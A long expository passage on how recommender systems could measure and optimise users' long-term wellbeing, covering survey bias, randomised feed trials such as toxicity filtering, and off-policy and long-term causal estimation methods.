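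According to Meta (2026), a similar model for Facebook Reels predicts how well a video matches someone's interests, and it also takes predictions of engagement as inputs. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports, using Meta's figures, that precision in identifying interesting videos rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. More than a third of the videos the new model identifies as interesting are therefore still misclassified. Ranking by the prediction also tends to select videos that the model overrates. To detect this, a service needs to keep collecting new survey answers about randomly chosen videos.

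### Who answers, and what they mean

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, which can bias the results. Suppose 10,000 users see a question after the same video. Half of them are keen on surveys, and in this group 4% answer and 30% dislike the video. In the other half, 1% answer and 10% dislike it. The service receives 250 answers, of which 65 (26%) are dislikes, although only 20% of all the users disliked the video.

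TikTok's correction uses a second model to predict each user's probability of answering, and weights each answer by 1 divided by that probability. In the example, each keen user's answer counts as 25 people and each reluctant user's as 100, which gives 2,000 dislikes out of 10,000, the correct 20%. On real data, the correction raised the satisfaction model's AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

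The weights can't correct for a difference in response rates that the second model doesn't predict. If 10% of otherwise identical users dislike a video, and disliking it makes them twice as likely to answer, about 18% of the answers will be dislikes, even after weighting. This is a serious risk for a wellbeing survey, since depression may make someone less likely to answer.

The timing of a survey also affects who answers it. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so it gets no answers from people who skip at once. Meta's survey appeared at random, including after skipped videos.

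The wording of a survey question can change the answers as much as the video does. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Some users may tap at random, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

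There is little evidence that the survey answers are reliable. Meta's intent-to-return answers, averaged by user and type of content, correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether videos were worth the user's time and at 0.58 with answers about interests. These correlations are evidence that the questions overlap, but they don't measure whether someone would answer the same question the same way twice. Meta also interviewed eight people about the wording and reports 87.5% agreement (seven out of eight) on what it meant.

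Users' standards can also shift. Suppose a better feed improves Nadia's experience by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but after two months she expects good videos and rates everything 0.3 points lower. The survey then records a gain of 0.1 points. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because only the people with the better feed have raised their standards. Asking both groups to rate the same few videos would reveal part of the shift.

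### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided the prediction problem by asking people about every item. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

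Overall, readers wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets (0.06 SD), but among political tweets they wanted the algorithm's choices less (0.18 SD). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers reported feeling angrier (0.27 SD), but also happier (0.12 SD).

The researchers then built a third list from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each answer 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this list made readers feel less angry, sad and anxious, and happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile. Part of the emotional improvement was almost inevitable, because people tend to reject tweets that have just annoyed them. However, GPT-4's judgements of what the tweets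 expressed gave similar results, so the difference wasn't only in how readers reacted.

The list became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without narrowing the range of views. The ranking could therefore follow stated preferences and still serve a second goal, at least in a pool this small.

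A platform has thousands of candidate items and survey answers for almost none of them, so it would have to rank by predicted answers and would probably get a weaker result. The study also measured reactions in a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether following stated preferences would leave anyone feeling better a month later.

### This video, the past two weeks, a whole life

People can be dissatisfied with an evening of videos even if they liked each one. If Nadia watches 80 funny clips until two in the morning, she may truthfully rate each one 5, and the sum of her ratings would rank the night among her best. Questions about longer periods can capture the lost sleep, but the answers are much harder to link to a particular ranking decision.

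| Period | Typical question | What could affect the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This video | Whether the user is satisfied with it | One recommendation, plus the user's mood |
| The past one or two weeks | How often the user felt cheerful, or whether they saw harassment | 350 to 700 recommendations, plus two weeks of life |
| Life as a whole | How satisfied the user is with life | Every recommendation, plus health, work and family |

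Answers about single videos are sparse, but more plentiful than answers about people's lives. At Kuaishou's rates, a service whose 100 million users each watch 50 videos a day could collect up to half a million answers daily, each tied to a known video. It could ask the same users about their lives only every month or two.

Questions about specific recent experiences are a useful middle ground. Meta has surveyed users about what they encountered in the previous seven days, such as bullying or nudity, and ranking changes often affect the answers. One workshop participant advised that "a narrow scope works", because reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers is possible but raising general wellbeing is quite difficult. Even satisfaction with the platform rarely changes enough to measure. An internal Facebook document described such metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in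 everyday product decisions".

Broad measures such as wellbeing typically move by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 12,600 completed questionnaires. If 40% of the variance in the answers is random error, a true effect of 0.05 SD shrinks to 0.039 SD of the recorded scores, and detecting it takes about 21,000 questionnaires.

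A service could test which survey answers about single videos predict users' wellbeing weeks later, but research on this is scarce. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for experiments, which surveys its regular readers repeatedly. The paper reports finding little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, including how long a change takes to have an effect. POPROX measures each concept with one question to keep the surveys short, and its team is still considering whether it must pay readers to respond.

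### Regret and deliberation

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends looking for evidence of what people want on reflection. A platform could convene small groups of users to examine in depth how its recommender should serve them, then apply their conclusions to everyone. A panel can weigh a whole evening of viewing against the individual clips, which a one-tap survey can't. The panel's conclusions would provide a standard for the reward, but the system would still need data to learn which recommendations meet it.

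The institute also proposes surveys, run from outside the company, of how many people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of their use. The results would work better as a check on the recommender than as a training signal. People may regret a whole evening without being able to name the video that prolonged it, and they can't report on items the app never showed them. Nadia, for example, would have had nothing to say about the running course if she had never seen it.

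### Return visits as evidence of value

Surveys might be unnecessary if people's comings and goings revealed what they value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a visit can bring someone back in two ways. Impulse has a strong effect that fades quickly, while real value has an effect that lasts. The rate of visits at any moment is

Rate = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂d)]

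Here μ is the person's basic rate of visits, and the sum covers all past visits, each d days ago. Each past visit triggers a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and both numbers depend on what the person watched. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the value effect fades more slowly, at rate β₂.

Suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.05 per day. An evening of funny clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and an evening with the running course has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4, so each leads to 0.5 extra visits in total. The clips produce 0.35 visits within a day and 0.07 after the first week, while the course produces 0.11 and 0.28. A system rewarded for next-day return would choose the clips, and one that separated the two effects would choose the course.

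Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, visit times generated by this model contain enough information to separate the two effects. They tested the method only on synthetic data generated by the model itself. Real behaviour may violate the model's central assumption, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out long-term addiction. Like a plain retention reward, it would probably count months of compulsive nightly visits as value.

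Pinterest uses returns to a particular item, which are easier to link to a recommendation than returns to the app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether someone will save a pin and come back to it, where coming back mostly means deliberately clicking on the saved pin within the next six days. Using this prediction in ranking raised the number of active users by 0.1%. Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence of usefulness than reopening an app, though people also go back to things that upset them.

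### Instructions in the user's own words

Users can also tell the system directly what they want through explicit controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers these controls the most robust evidence of long-term value where people use them, but few do. Most platforms at the workshop reported usage of a few per cent at most, except for following accounts. Defaults strongly affect which settings people end up with. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

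Written requests may be easier than menus. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) discusses controls that Meta announced for Facebook on 13 October 2026, which let people describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. A language model interprets the text, and recommendations can change within the same session. If Nadia wrote "help me start running", the app would have an outcome that she had chosen, which no click log contains, and she could report on it in one question on day 60. The app would still have to work out which videos helped.

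Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, so a request can conflict with what the person does next. Suppose Nadia asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one to the end because it frightens her. If the system treats her request as one more piece of evidence, enough viewing could outweigh it. Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while softer requests to see less can remain adjustable. Researchers could test whether excluded topics return, but he notes that passing the test wouldn't show that the controls improve mental health.

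## Trials that measured wellbeing weeks after a change to the feed

A few research teams have randomly assigned changes to people's feeds and asked about their wellbeing weeks later. Some, like Stray and colleagues, worked without the platforms' cooperation, using a browser extension that rearranges or hides posts as the page loads.

### Leaving the platform as a yardstick

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues that tested the biggest change anyone can make to a feed, which is to stop looking at it. In the first, published in 2020, people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which raised their subjective wellbeing by 0.09 SD. In the second, published in 2025, deactivating Facebook before the 2020 presidential election improved an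 index of happiness, depression and anxiety by roughly 0.06 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 52nd. By comparison, in another trial the paper cites, access to a mindfulness app improved an index of mental health by 0.46 SD after four weeks.

A ranking change could raise wellbeing by more than these figures, even though it leaves most of the service in place, because quitting removes the good parts along with the bad. Suppose half of Nadia's feed lowers her wellbeing by 0.20 SD and the other half raises it by 0.14 SD. She would gain 0.06 SD by quitting, but 0.20 SD from a ranking that removed only the harmful half.

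### Five rankings and one wellbeing scale

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings during and after the 2024 US presidential campaign. They designed two themselves and chose three through a competition among researchers. The table gives each ranking's effects in standard deviations (SDs). The polarisation index measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. The intervals for wellbeing extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

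| What the ranking does | Polarisation | Reported experience of the platforms | Wellbeing (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 (−0.061 to 0.049) |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 | −0.016 | 0.003 (−0.050 to 0.056) |
| Replaces political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | 0.013 (−0.042 to 0.068) |
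| Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 (−0.068 to 0.042) |
| Adds posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 (−0.071 to 0.039) |
| All five pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 (−0.040 to 0.034) |

The pooled wellbeing estimate is very close to zero. Its interval excludes an average gain as large as the 0.06 SD from quitting Facebook, and an average loss of more than 0.04 SD. With a standard error of 0.019, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053 SD. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.02 or 0.03 SD, which might still matter on a platform with billions of users.

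The results for single rankings are less precise. The five wellbeing estimates run from −0.016 to 0.013, each with a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the trial can't show which ranking was best for wellbeing. It does show differences on narrower outcomes. One is an index of reported experiences, based on questions such as whether people had learned something useful on a platform in the past two weeks or had seen something that affected them negatively. Adding news lowered this index the most, although it also reduced polarisation the most. Stray and colleagues don't know why the index fell, but suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that unfamiliar sources may have displaced posts people valued.

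The null result for wellbeing may also reflect limited exposure to the new rankings, since the extension changed feeds only on desktops, where participants averaged about 8.5 active minutes a day on the three platforms. About half of them reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day. If the new rankings had covered all of that use, their effects could have been several times larger, whether positive or negative.

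The final wellbeing answers came about 12 to 19 weeks after the changes, rather than six months. The rankings started between 6 September and 21 October, depending on the ranking and the platform, and the last survey ran from 10 to 20 January. The published estimate combines the final answers with answers from the week before the election. For three of the rankings, that earlier survey came only 8 to 15 days after the changes on Facebook began. The wellbeing scale covers the past two weeks, so some answers included days before the change. The estimate averages over these delays, so it can't show whether an effect grew or faded.

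### From 255,449 people to 3,739 final answers

Stray and colleagues lost people at every step of the trial:

| Stage | People |
| --- | --- |
| Started the screening questionnaire | 255,449 |
| Were eligible | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Also kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
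| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The final survey received 22% as many responses as the first. At least 1,500 people still had the extension in January but didn't answer the survey, so the researchers could see what they clicked on but not how they were feeling.

Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that went on finding participants rather than paying them for surveys. That is more than $100 for each final answer, although the participants received $5. The researchers recruited through more than a dozen market research firms and believe they used up most of the participants the industry could supply in those weeks, so a bigger budget wouldn't have found people any faster. They suspect that many people left because they were confused about when they would be paid, which clearer messages might have prevented.

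The wellbeing estimate compares each person's later answers with their own first answers, so it excludes people who completed only the first survey. Of the 9,386 people in the main sample, about 5,000 (53%) answered at least one later survey. The treated and control groups answered at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't bias the comparison much. But the result may not apply to the people who dropped out, for example if those who felt worst stopped answering in every group.

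The researchers also asked questions more often, by having the extension place one in the feed each week, chosen at random from a short list. One question was whether reading the platform that day made the person feel angry, sad or disgusted. The researchers detected no effect in the 2,297 answers to it over the whole trial, but the estimate was far too imprecise to rule one out.

### Hiding toxic posts

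Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a much larger effect in their 2026 trial, and it was harmful. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the larger trial, and the extension ran on the same three platforms. It used a classifier that predicts what share of human raters would call a post toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. For 60% of participants, the extension hid every post and comment with a predicted share above 0.33. For half of this group, it also filtered language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human.

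The other 40% formed two control groups. The extension hid nothing for one group and, for the other, hid posts at random at about the same rate as the filter. The second group is valuable because missing posts alone might make people feel worse. If so, hiding posts at random should make them feel as bad as hiding toxic ones.

The researchers recruited 1,394 people in two waves, one during the 2024 campaign and one in mid-2025, and analysed the 664 who used the platforms with the extension and answered the survey after six weeks. The filter reduced toxic items to 0.05% of what the treated groups saw, compared with 7.75% for the control groups.

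After six weeks, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 SD higher in the treated groups (standard error 0.05). The anxiety score rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale, and the depression score by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. When the analysis also included a twelve-week survey, symptoms were 0.17 SD higher at six weeks and 0.13 SD higher at twelve.

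Hiding random posts had no detectable effect on symptoms. Compared with hiding nothing, it changed them by −0.08 SD with a standard error of 0.08, so the interval runs from an improvement of 0.24 SD to a worsening of 0.08 SD. Missing posts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 0.15 SD. The filter's effect also looks larger when compared with random hiding, at 0.20 SD, which implies a difference of only about 0.12 SD between the filter group and the group with nothing hidden.

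The researchers' main explanation for why people felt worse without insults in their feeds is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Hostile posts often come from people the user knows or from the user's own political side, and they show that others are around and care about the same things. The harm was greater for people who saw a larger share of posts from ordinary personal accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic.

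The loneliness figure comes from only 342 survey responses, or about 171 people answering twice, because the researchers added the questions partway through the study. Including later answers from the first wave reduces the figure to 0.21 SD. The researchers treat the comparisons between types of user as descriptive because the trial didn't randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds. Loneliness is a plausible explanation, but the trial didn't manipulate it either.

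### Weighing 0.15 against zero

An effect of 0.15 SD is surprisingly large, because it exceeds the benefit of leaving Facebook for four weeks even though the filter removed less than a tenth of what people saw. The most similar change in the larger trial, a ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, changed wellbeing by 0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.027. If better wellbeing and fewer symptoms are roughly the same thing, the two trials differ by 0.153 SD, which is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. If both trials measured the same effect, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

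The trials probably didn't measure the same effect. The larger trial moved toxic posts down the feed but didn't remove them, so people could still scroll to them. Its ranking also promoted compassionate and curious posts, which might have offset a loss. The trials also used different outcome measures, and a scale of how often someone feels cheerful and rested may be less responsive than a list of symptoms.

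Chance may still have inflated the smaller trial's estimate. With a standard error of 0.05, a result has to reach about 0.10 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the significant results from many repetitions of the trial would average about 0.125 SD. But there are reasons not to dismiss the study. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, the two waves gave similar results, and treated participants were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed.

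A simple precision-weighted average of the trials gives the larger one more than three times the weight and puts the increase in symptoms at about 0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08. This average is a rough guide at best when the interventions differ this much, but it suggests that a service should take the possibility of harm seriously without planning around a figure of 0.15 SD. Repeating the toxicity filter trial with several thousand people would be far more useful than further analysis of the same 664 people.

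### When clicks, dislike and symptoms disagree

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports a trial with 742 users that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Time on other social sites rose by 1.8 minutes a day. The fall in the index is only marginally significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between the same person's days, but the evidence for the fall on Facebook is stronger.

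The researchers then ran an experiment with 4,120 people on a survey site. Participants practised copying out the text of social media posts, the second of which was either toxic or milder. In one pair of versions, which differed by a single word, the writer expressed hatred of Black people in the toxic version and of Mondays in the milder one. A second pair contrasted a profane insult with a polite one. The toxic versions made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so.

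Participants also stated the lowest payment they would accept for copying out 100 more posts. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for $0.62 (0.09 SD) more, although they should have asked for less if people enjoy what they click on. Profanity made almost no difference to the payment, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. They found the hateful post less entertaining than its milder version. The evidence that toxicity immediately makes people worse off is therefore limited to hateful posts, and it is weak even there, because the $0.62 difference is no longer significant without the pilot study's participants. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, whose dissertation *Essays on Economics of Media* (2025) includes this work, concludes that toxicity can raise engagement and reduce welfare, but calls the welfare results mixed.

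Taken at face value, the findings imply that the right ranking decision depends on what the system is rewarded for. Suppose Nadia's app has to decide whether to show her a hostile argument. An app rewarded for clicks should show it, while one penalized for showing posts that people dislike reading should hide it. If the app is rewarded for reducing her symptoms six weeks later, the 2026 trial suggests it should show the argument. In that case, an app that used immediate dislike as a surrogate for later wellbeing would give the post credit with the wrong sign.

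But this conflict may not be real. The survey experiment measured reactions to one post from a stranger in a paid task, whereas the 2026 trial removed everything above a threshold, including quarrels among people's friends. Hateful posts might be harmful both immediately and weeks later, while other toxic posts make people feel less alone. In that case, each type of post would have consistent effects over time, and the mistake would be treating all toxic posts alike. A trial could test this by filtering only hateful posts for one group and only milder hostility for another, and asking the same people about both their immediate reactions and their later symptoms.

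The 2025 study included a wellbeing survey of its own participants at the end of the six weeks, but only 370 answered. Their wellbeing index was 0.04 SD lower with the filter, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.17. That is compatible with no effect, the harm found in 2026, or a benefit of similar size. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say the sample was too small for the result to be conclusive.

### What a trial can label

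Like any A/B test, these trials measure the effects of whole policies, not single decisions. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items but got just one wellbeing estimate for each of five rankings. The estimate for added news doesn't show whether a particular headline helped someone, or whether ten headlines a day would have been better than five.

Although the toxicity filter applies one simple rule, the 0.15 SD is the effect of applying it for six weeks, not of any single decision to hide a post. Suppose a participant would have seen 100 items a day over those six weeks, about 330 of them toxic in total. Dividing the effect equally attributes less than 0.0005 SD to each hidden post. If loneliness explains the effect, equal shares are also wrong, because a few posts from friends may provide most of the company and hundreds from strangers almost none.

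Researchers can link changes in wellbeing to more specific ranking decisions by randomising narrower rules. To test the idea about friends, they could hide toxic posts from personal accounts for one group, and toxic posts from public figures and organisations for another. If the first filter raised symptoms by 0.12 SD and the second by 0.03, a reliable comparison would take about 3,900 completed questionnaires, slightly more than the larger trial collected in January. A platform wouldn't have to pay $100 for each answer, since it already has the users and can change their feeds on phones as well as desktops.

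Testing several changes at once would also make better use of the answers. In the larger trial, each person got one of the five rankings or none, so the standard error for each ranking was nearly 0.03. If the researchers had instead tested five compatible changes, flipping a separate coin for each change for every person, each answer would have counted towards all five estimates. The same number of people would then have given standard errors of about 0.017, provided the changes didn't alter one another's effects. Over several years, a service could use this method to learn about a few dozen settings, such as the share of news or the number of late-night notifications.

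Even a label for a whole policy applies only to the policy as it ran. One of the five rankings in the larger trial changed its minimum share of political and social posts twice in October, and in November it began filtering out local politics. Another lost its supply of newly checked posts around 12 January, midway through the final survey, and fell back on older ones. The estimates also cover only people whose own feeds changed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that their trial didn't measure how toxic posts affect the people they target or violence offline, and they don't recommend that platforms stop moderating. They suggest that platforms could put a warning on toxic posts and let users decide whether to look, a different policy that would need its own trial.

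## Models from decisions to outcomes: logs, simulators and hidden causes

A service could use trials to learn about a few dozen settings over several years. To evaluate thousands of individual decisions, it would have to rely on its logs, perhaps with questionnaire answers added. A model fitted to these records can forecast wellbeing accurately and still misidentify which decisions improve it.

### An accurate forecast and a bad decision

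Suppose Nadia's app has 10,000 users, and half of them are in low spirits. Without soothing videos, these people would score 50 out of 100 on a wellbeing scale on day 60, and the others would score 65. Soothing videos raise anyone's score by 2 points. The ranking favors these videos for people who scroll late at night, because such people tend to finish them. As a result, it shows the videos to 80% of the people in low spirits and 20% of the others.

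| | In low spirits | Others | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saw soothing videos | 4,000 people scoring 52 | 1,000 people scoring 67 | 55 |
| Didn't see them | 1,000 people scoring 50 | 4,000 people scoring 65 | 62 |

A model trained on these logs predicts scores 7 points lower for people who see soothing videos. Its predictions are correct on average for both rows, because being shown a soothing video is a sign of low mood. But engineers who used the model to choose videos would remove the soothing ones, expecting the average score to rise from 58.5 to 62, when it would actually fall to 57.5. Mood is a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the decision and the outcome.

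Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect in real records too. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compares a randomised experiment on class size, Project STAR, with school records from New York. Small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181 in the experiment, but in the records, children in small classes scored 0.087 lower. Adjusting for recorded characteristics didn't resolve the disagreement. A likely reason is that children who were going to do badly were more often in small classes.

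Confounding is easier to remove in a recommender than in a school system, because engineers wrote the rule that makes the choices. If the ranking depends only on recorded inputs and deliberate randomness, two users with identical inputs see different videos only by chance, whatever their moods, so comparing them removes the confounding. The analyst has to compare users on every input the ranker used, because a summary such as their favourite topics could let mood confound the comparison again. The comparison covers only what the app offered, because mood directly affects what people search for, how far they scroll and what they watch to the end.

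### Weights that multiply

Off-policy evaluation uses those recorded choices to estimate how a new policy would have performed. The standard method gives each user an importance weight, which is the product of one ratio per decision:

Weight = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action in the logged state, π₀ is the old policy's, and T is the number of decisions. Multiplying each user's outcome by their weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average outcome under the new policy, provided the old policy had some chance of choosing every action the new one might choose. A feed that always shows its highest-scoring posts fails this condition because it never shows any others.

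Suppose the old policy shows a running video or a music clip with equal probability, and the new one shows the running video 65.8% of the time. Each running video in the log multiplies a user's weight by 1.316, and each clip multiplies it by 0.684. This factor averages 1, but its second moment (the average of its square) is 1.1. If the decisions are independent, the second moments also multiply, so after 100 decisions the weight's second moment is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The logs of 14 million users then provide roughly as much information as a trial of the new policy on 1,000 people. A typical user's weight is about 0.005, and the result depends mostly on the few users whose histories happened to contain many running videos.

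Nadia's feed involves a hundred decisions every two days, and over her 60 days the second moment reaches about 10¹²⁴. It stays below 2 only if the new policy shows running videos at most 50.8% of the time instead of 50%, which adds about 23 of them in 3,000 decisions. Logs can therefore evaluate a policy over this horizon only if it hardly differs from the old one, in which case its effect on wellbeing is probably too small to detect.

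Some simple fixes help a little. An analyst can weight each reward by only the ratios up to the moment it arrived, but this doesn't help with a questionnaire on day 60, which arrives after all of them. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate steadier, though its variance can still grow exponentially. YouTube's REINFORCE system kept only the first ratio, which reduced the variance but introduced bias.

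### Weighting situations instead of histories

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the long product by comparing how often the two policies put a user in each state. Their estimate rests on the identity

Average reward = E[ w(s) × π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) × r(s, a) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for an action in a state, E is the average over the old policy's steps, and w(s) is how many times more often state s occurs under the new policy. One of their examples is an agent moving around a circle of states. The old policy usually moves it clockwise and the new one usually moves it anticlockwise. The routes differ so much that the product of ratios has enormous variance, but both policies visit every state equally often. Every w(s) is therefore 1, and the weight never contains more than a single action ratio.

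In general, w has to be estimated from the old policy's logs alone. For long-run averages, Liu and colleagues use a balance condition that a state's weight must equal the previous state's weight times the action ratio, averaged over the logged steps that lead into the state. Their algorithm chooses the weights that minimize the largest detectable violation of this condition. In a 2,000-state task where a taxi moves around a 5-by-5 grid, it was almost as accurate as trying out the new policy. Longer sequences made it more accurate but made the standard weights less accurate. It also did better in most comparisons on a pendulum task and in a traffic-light simulator.

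These tasks have states that record everything relevant. If a feed's state is the user's whole history, each state can arise in only one way, so its weight is again the product of all the earlier ratios. A summary, such as the past week's viewing by topic, keeps the weights small. But two users with the same summary may differ in mood, or in whether they have taken up running, and the method treats them as the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case every estimator's error depends exponentially on the horizon. Their method works when the environment's structure is simple enough, and nobody has shown that this is true of a user's wellbeing.

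### Weighting early responses

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use early signals to reduce the noise without assuming that those signals capture everything. They split the expected late outcome in two:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

In their notation, x describes the user, a is the recommended item and s is the user's early responses, such as clicks and likes. The part g depends on the item only through those responses, and the part h is the rest of the item's effect. A surrogate index assumes that h is zero.

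For g, the method weights each logged user by how much more common their early responses would be under the new policy. Suppose the old policy picks one of 1,000 videos at random and the new one always picks the same video. The usual weight is 1,000 for one user in 1,000 and zero for everyone else, so its second moment is 1,000. If 10% of users save a video under the old policy and 15% would under the new one, the new weights are 1.5 for users who saved and 0.94 for users who didn't, and the second moment is only 1.03. For h, the method regresses the late outcome on the user, the item and the early responses. Saito and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if h is zero, or if the regression gets the differences between items right for users with the same early responses.

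They tested the method on about four million users of a music streaming service, who had each received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. The early signals were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes at day 7, and the late outcome was streams at day 21. The next-best method's mean squared error was 9% to 15% higher than this method's (a typical error 4% to 7% larger), and the surrogate approach's was 11% to 19% higher. These gains are modest, and the outcome was fairly easy to predict because streams were also one of the early signals.

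The method also treats each recommendation as a single decision with one later outcome, so it doesn't deal with the product of 3,000 ratios. For wellbeing, clicks and likes would probably explain little of a video's effect, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the regression for h, which would have to learn from the same sparse, noisy questionnaire answers that made the problem hard. Like the surrogate index, the method requires the old logs and the new test to be comparable.

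### Short experiments and long records

A service may have a two-week A/B test and, separately, years of records in which hidden causes influenced what people saw. Combining them can help estimate the late effect, which the test is too short to measure and the records alone measure with bias. The test gives the true early effect, and subtracting it from the early effect estimated from the records gives the early bias from hidden causes. To correct the late estimate, the analyst needs an assumption about how the early and late biases are related.

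One option is to assume that the two biases are equal, as *Nonparametric Heterogeneous Long-term Causal Effect Estimation via Data Combination* (2025) does for people with the same recorded characteristics. In the class-size data, the third-grade bias is −0.087 − 0.181 = −0.268. In the New York records, children in small classes scored 0.183 lower in eighth grade. If the bias was the same then, the true effect was −0.183 + 0.268 = +0.085. The data can't confirm that the bias stayed the same. If it had grown by a third between the two grades, the effect would be about +0.17.

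The class-size study by Athey and colleagues instead assumes latent unconfoundedness, meaning that the early outcome captures everything about the hidden causes that matters for the late one. The records show how children in small classes with a given third-grade score did in eighth grade. The experiment shows the third-grade scores of children randomly assigned to small classes. Combining the two gives the average eighth-grade score that small classes would produce. Comparing this with the same estimate for regular classes gives the effect, which was positive. For a feed, the early outcome would have to measure mood well enough that nothing else about a person's mood affected both what they saw and how they felt on day 60. A count of clicks is unlikely to measure mood that well.

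Van Goffrier, Maystre and Gilligan-Lee (2023), in *Estimating long-term causal effects from short-term experiments and long-term observational data*, show how to manage without such a measure if all the effects are linear. Their equations, leaving out the random noise in each, are

X = dW,  M = cX + εW,  Y = aM + bW

where W is the hidden cause, X the treatment, M an early result and Y the late outcome. The experiment reveals c, and the aim is to find a.

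Suppose W is free time, averaging 3 hours a day, X is the number of running videos someone watches in a month, and M is the number of times they go running that month. Each daily hour of free time adds 2 videos and directly adds 1 run (d = 2, ε = 1), and each video causes half a run (c = 0.5). People then average 6 videos and 6 runs. The experiment shows that the videos account for 0.5 × 6 = 3 of those runs, so free time must account for the other 3, or 0.5 runs per video watched. The analyst subtracts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 run per video from each person's total. The remainder still varies between people but no longer depends on free time, so it works as an instrument, a source of variation in running that is unrelated to the hidden cause. If wellbeing rises by 0.02 SD for every extra run from this source, then a = 0.02, and each video adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 SD.

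The argument needs several conditions:

- The effects are straight lines. An extension allows some curves, but the proof that its bias is small requires the hidden cause to determine the treatment almost completely.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early result. If the videos also cost people sleep, the method misses it.
- The hidden cause has an average other than zero, and nothing else contributes to the averages of X and M. If everyone also ran twice a month out of habit, the analyst would wrongly attribute those runs to free time, and the remainder would be confounded again.
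- The numbers stay away from a point where the formula divides by zero. With equal noise in videos and runs, this happens when c × ε/d = 1. It is 0.25 in the example.

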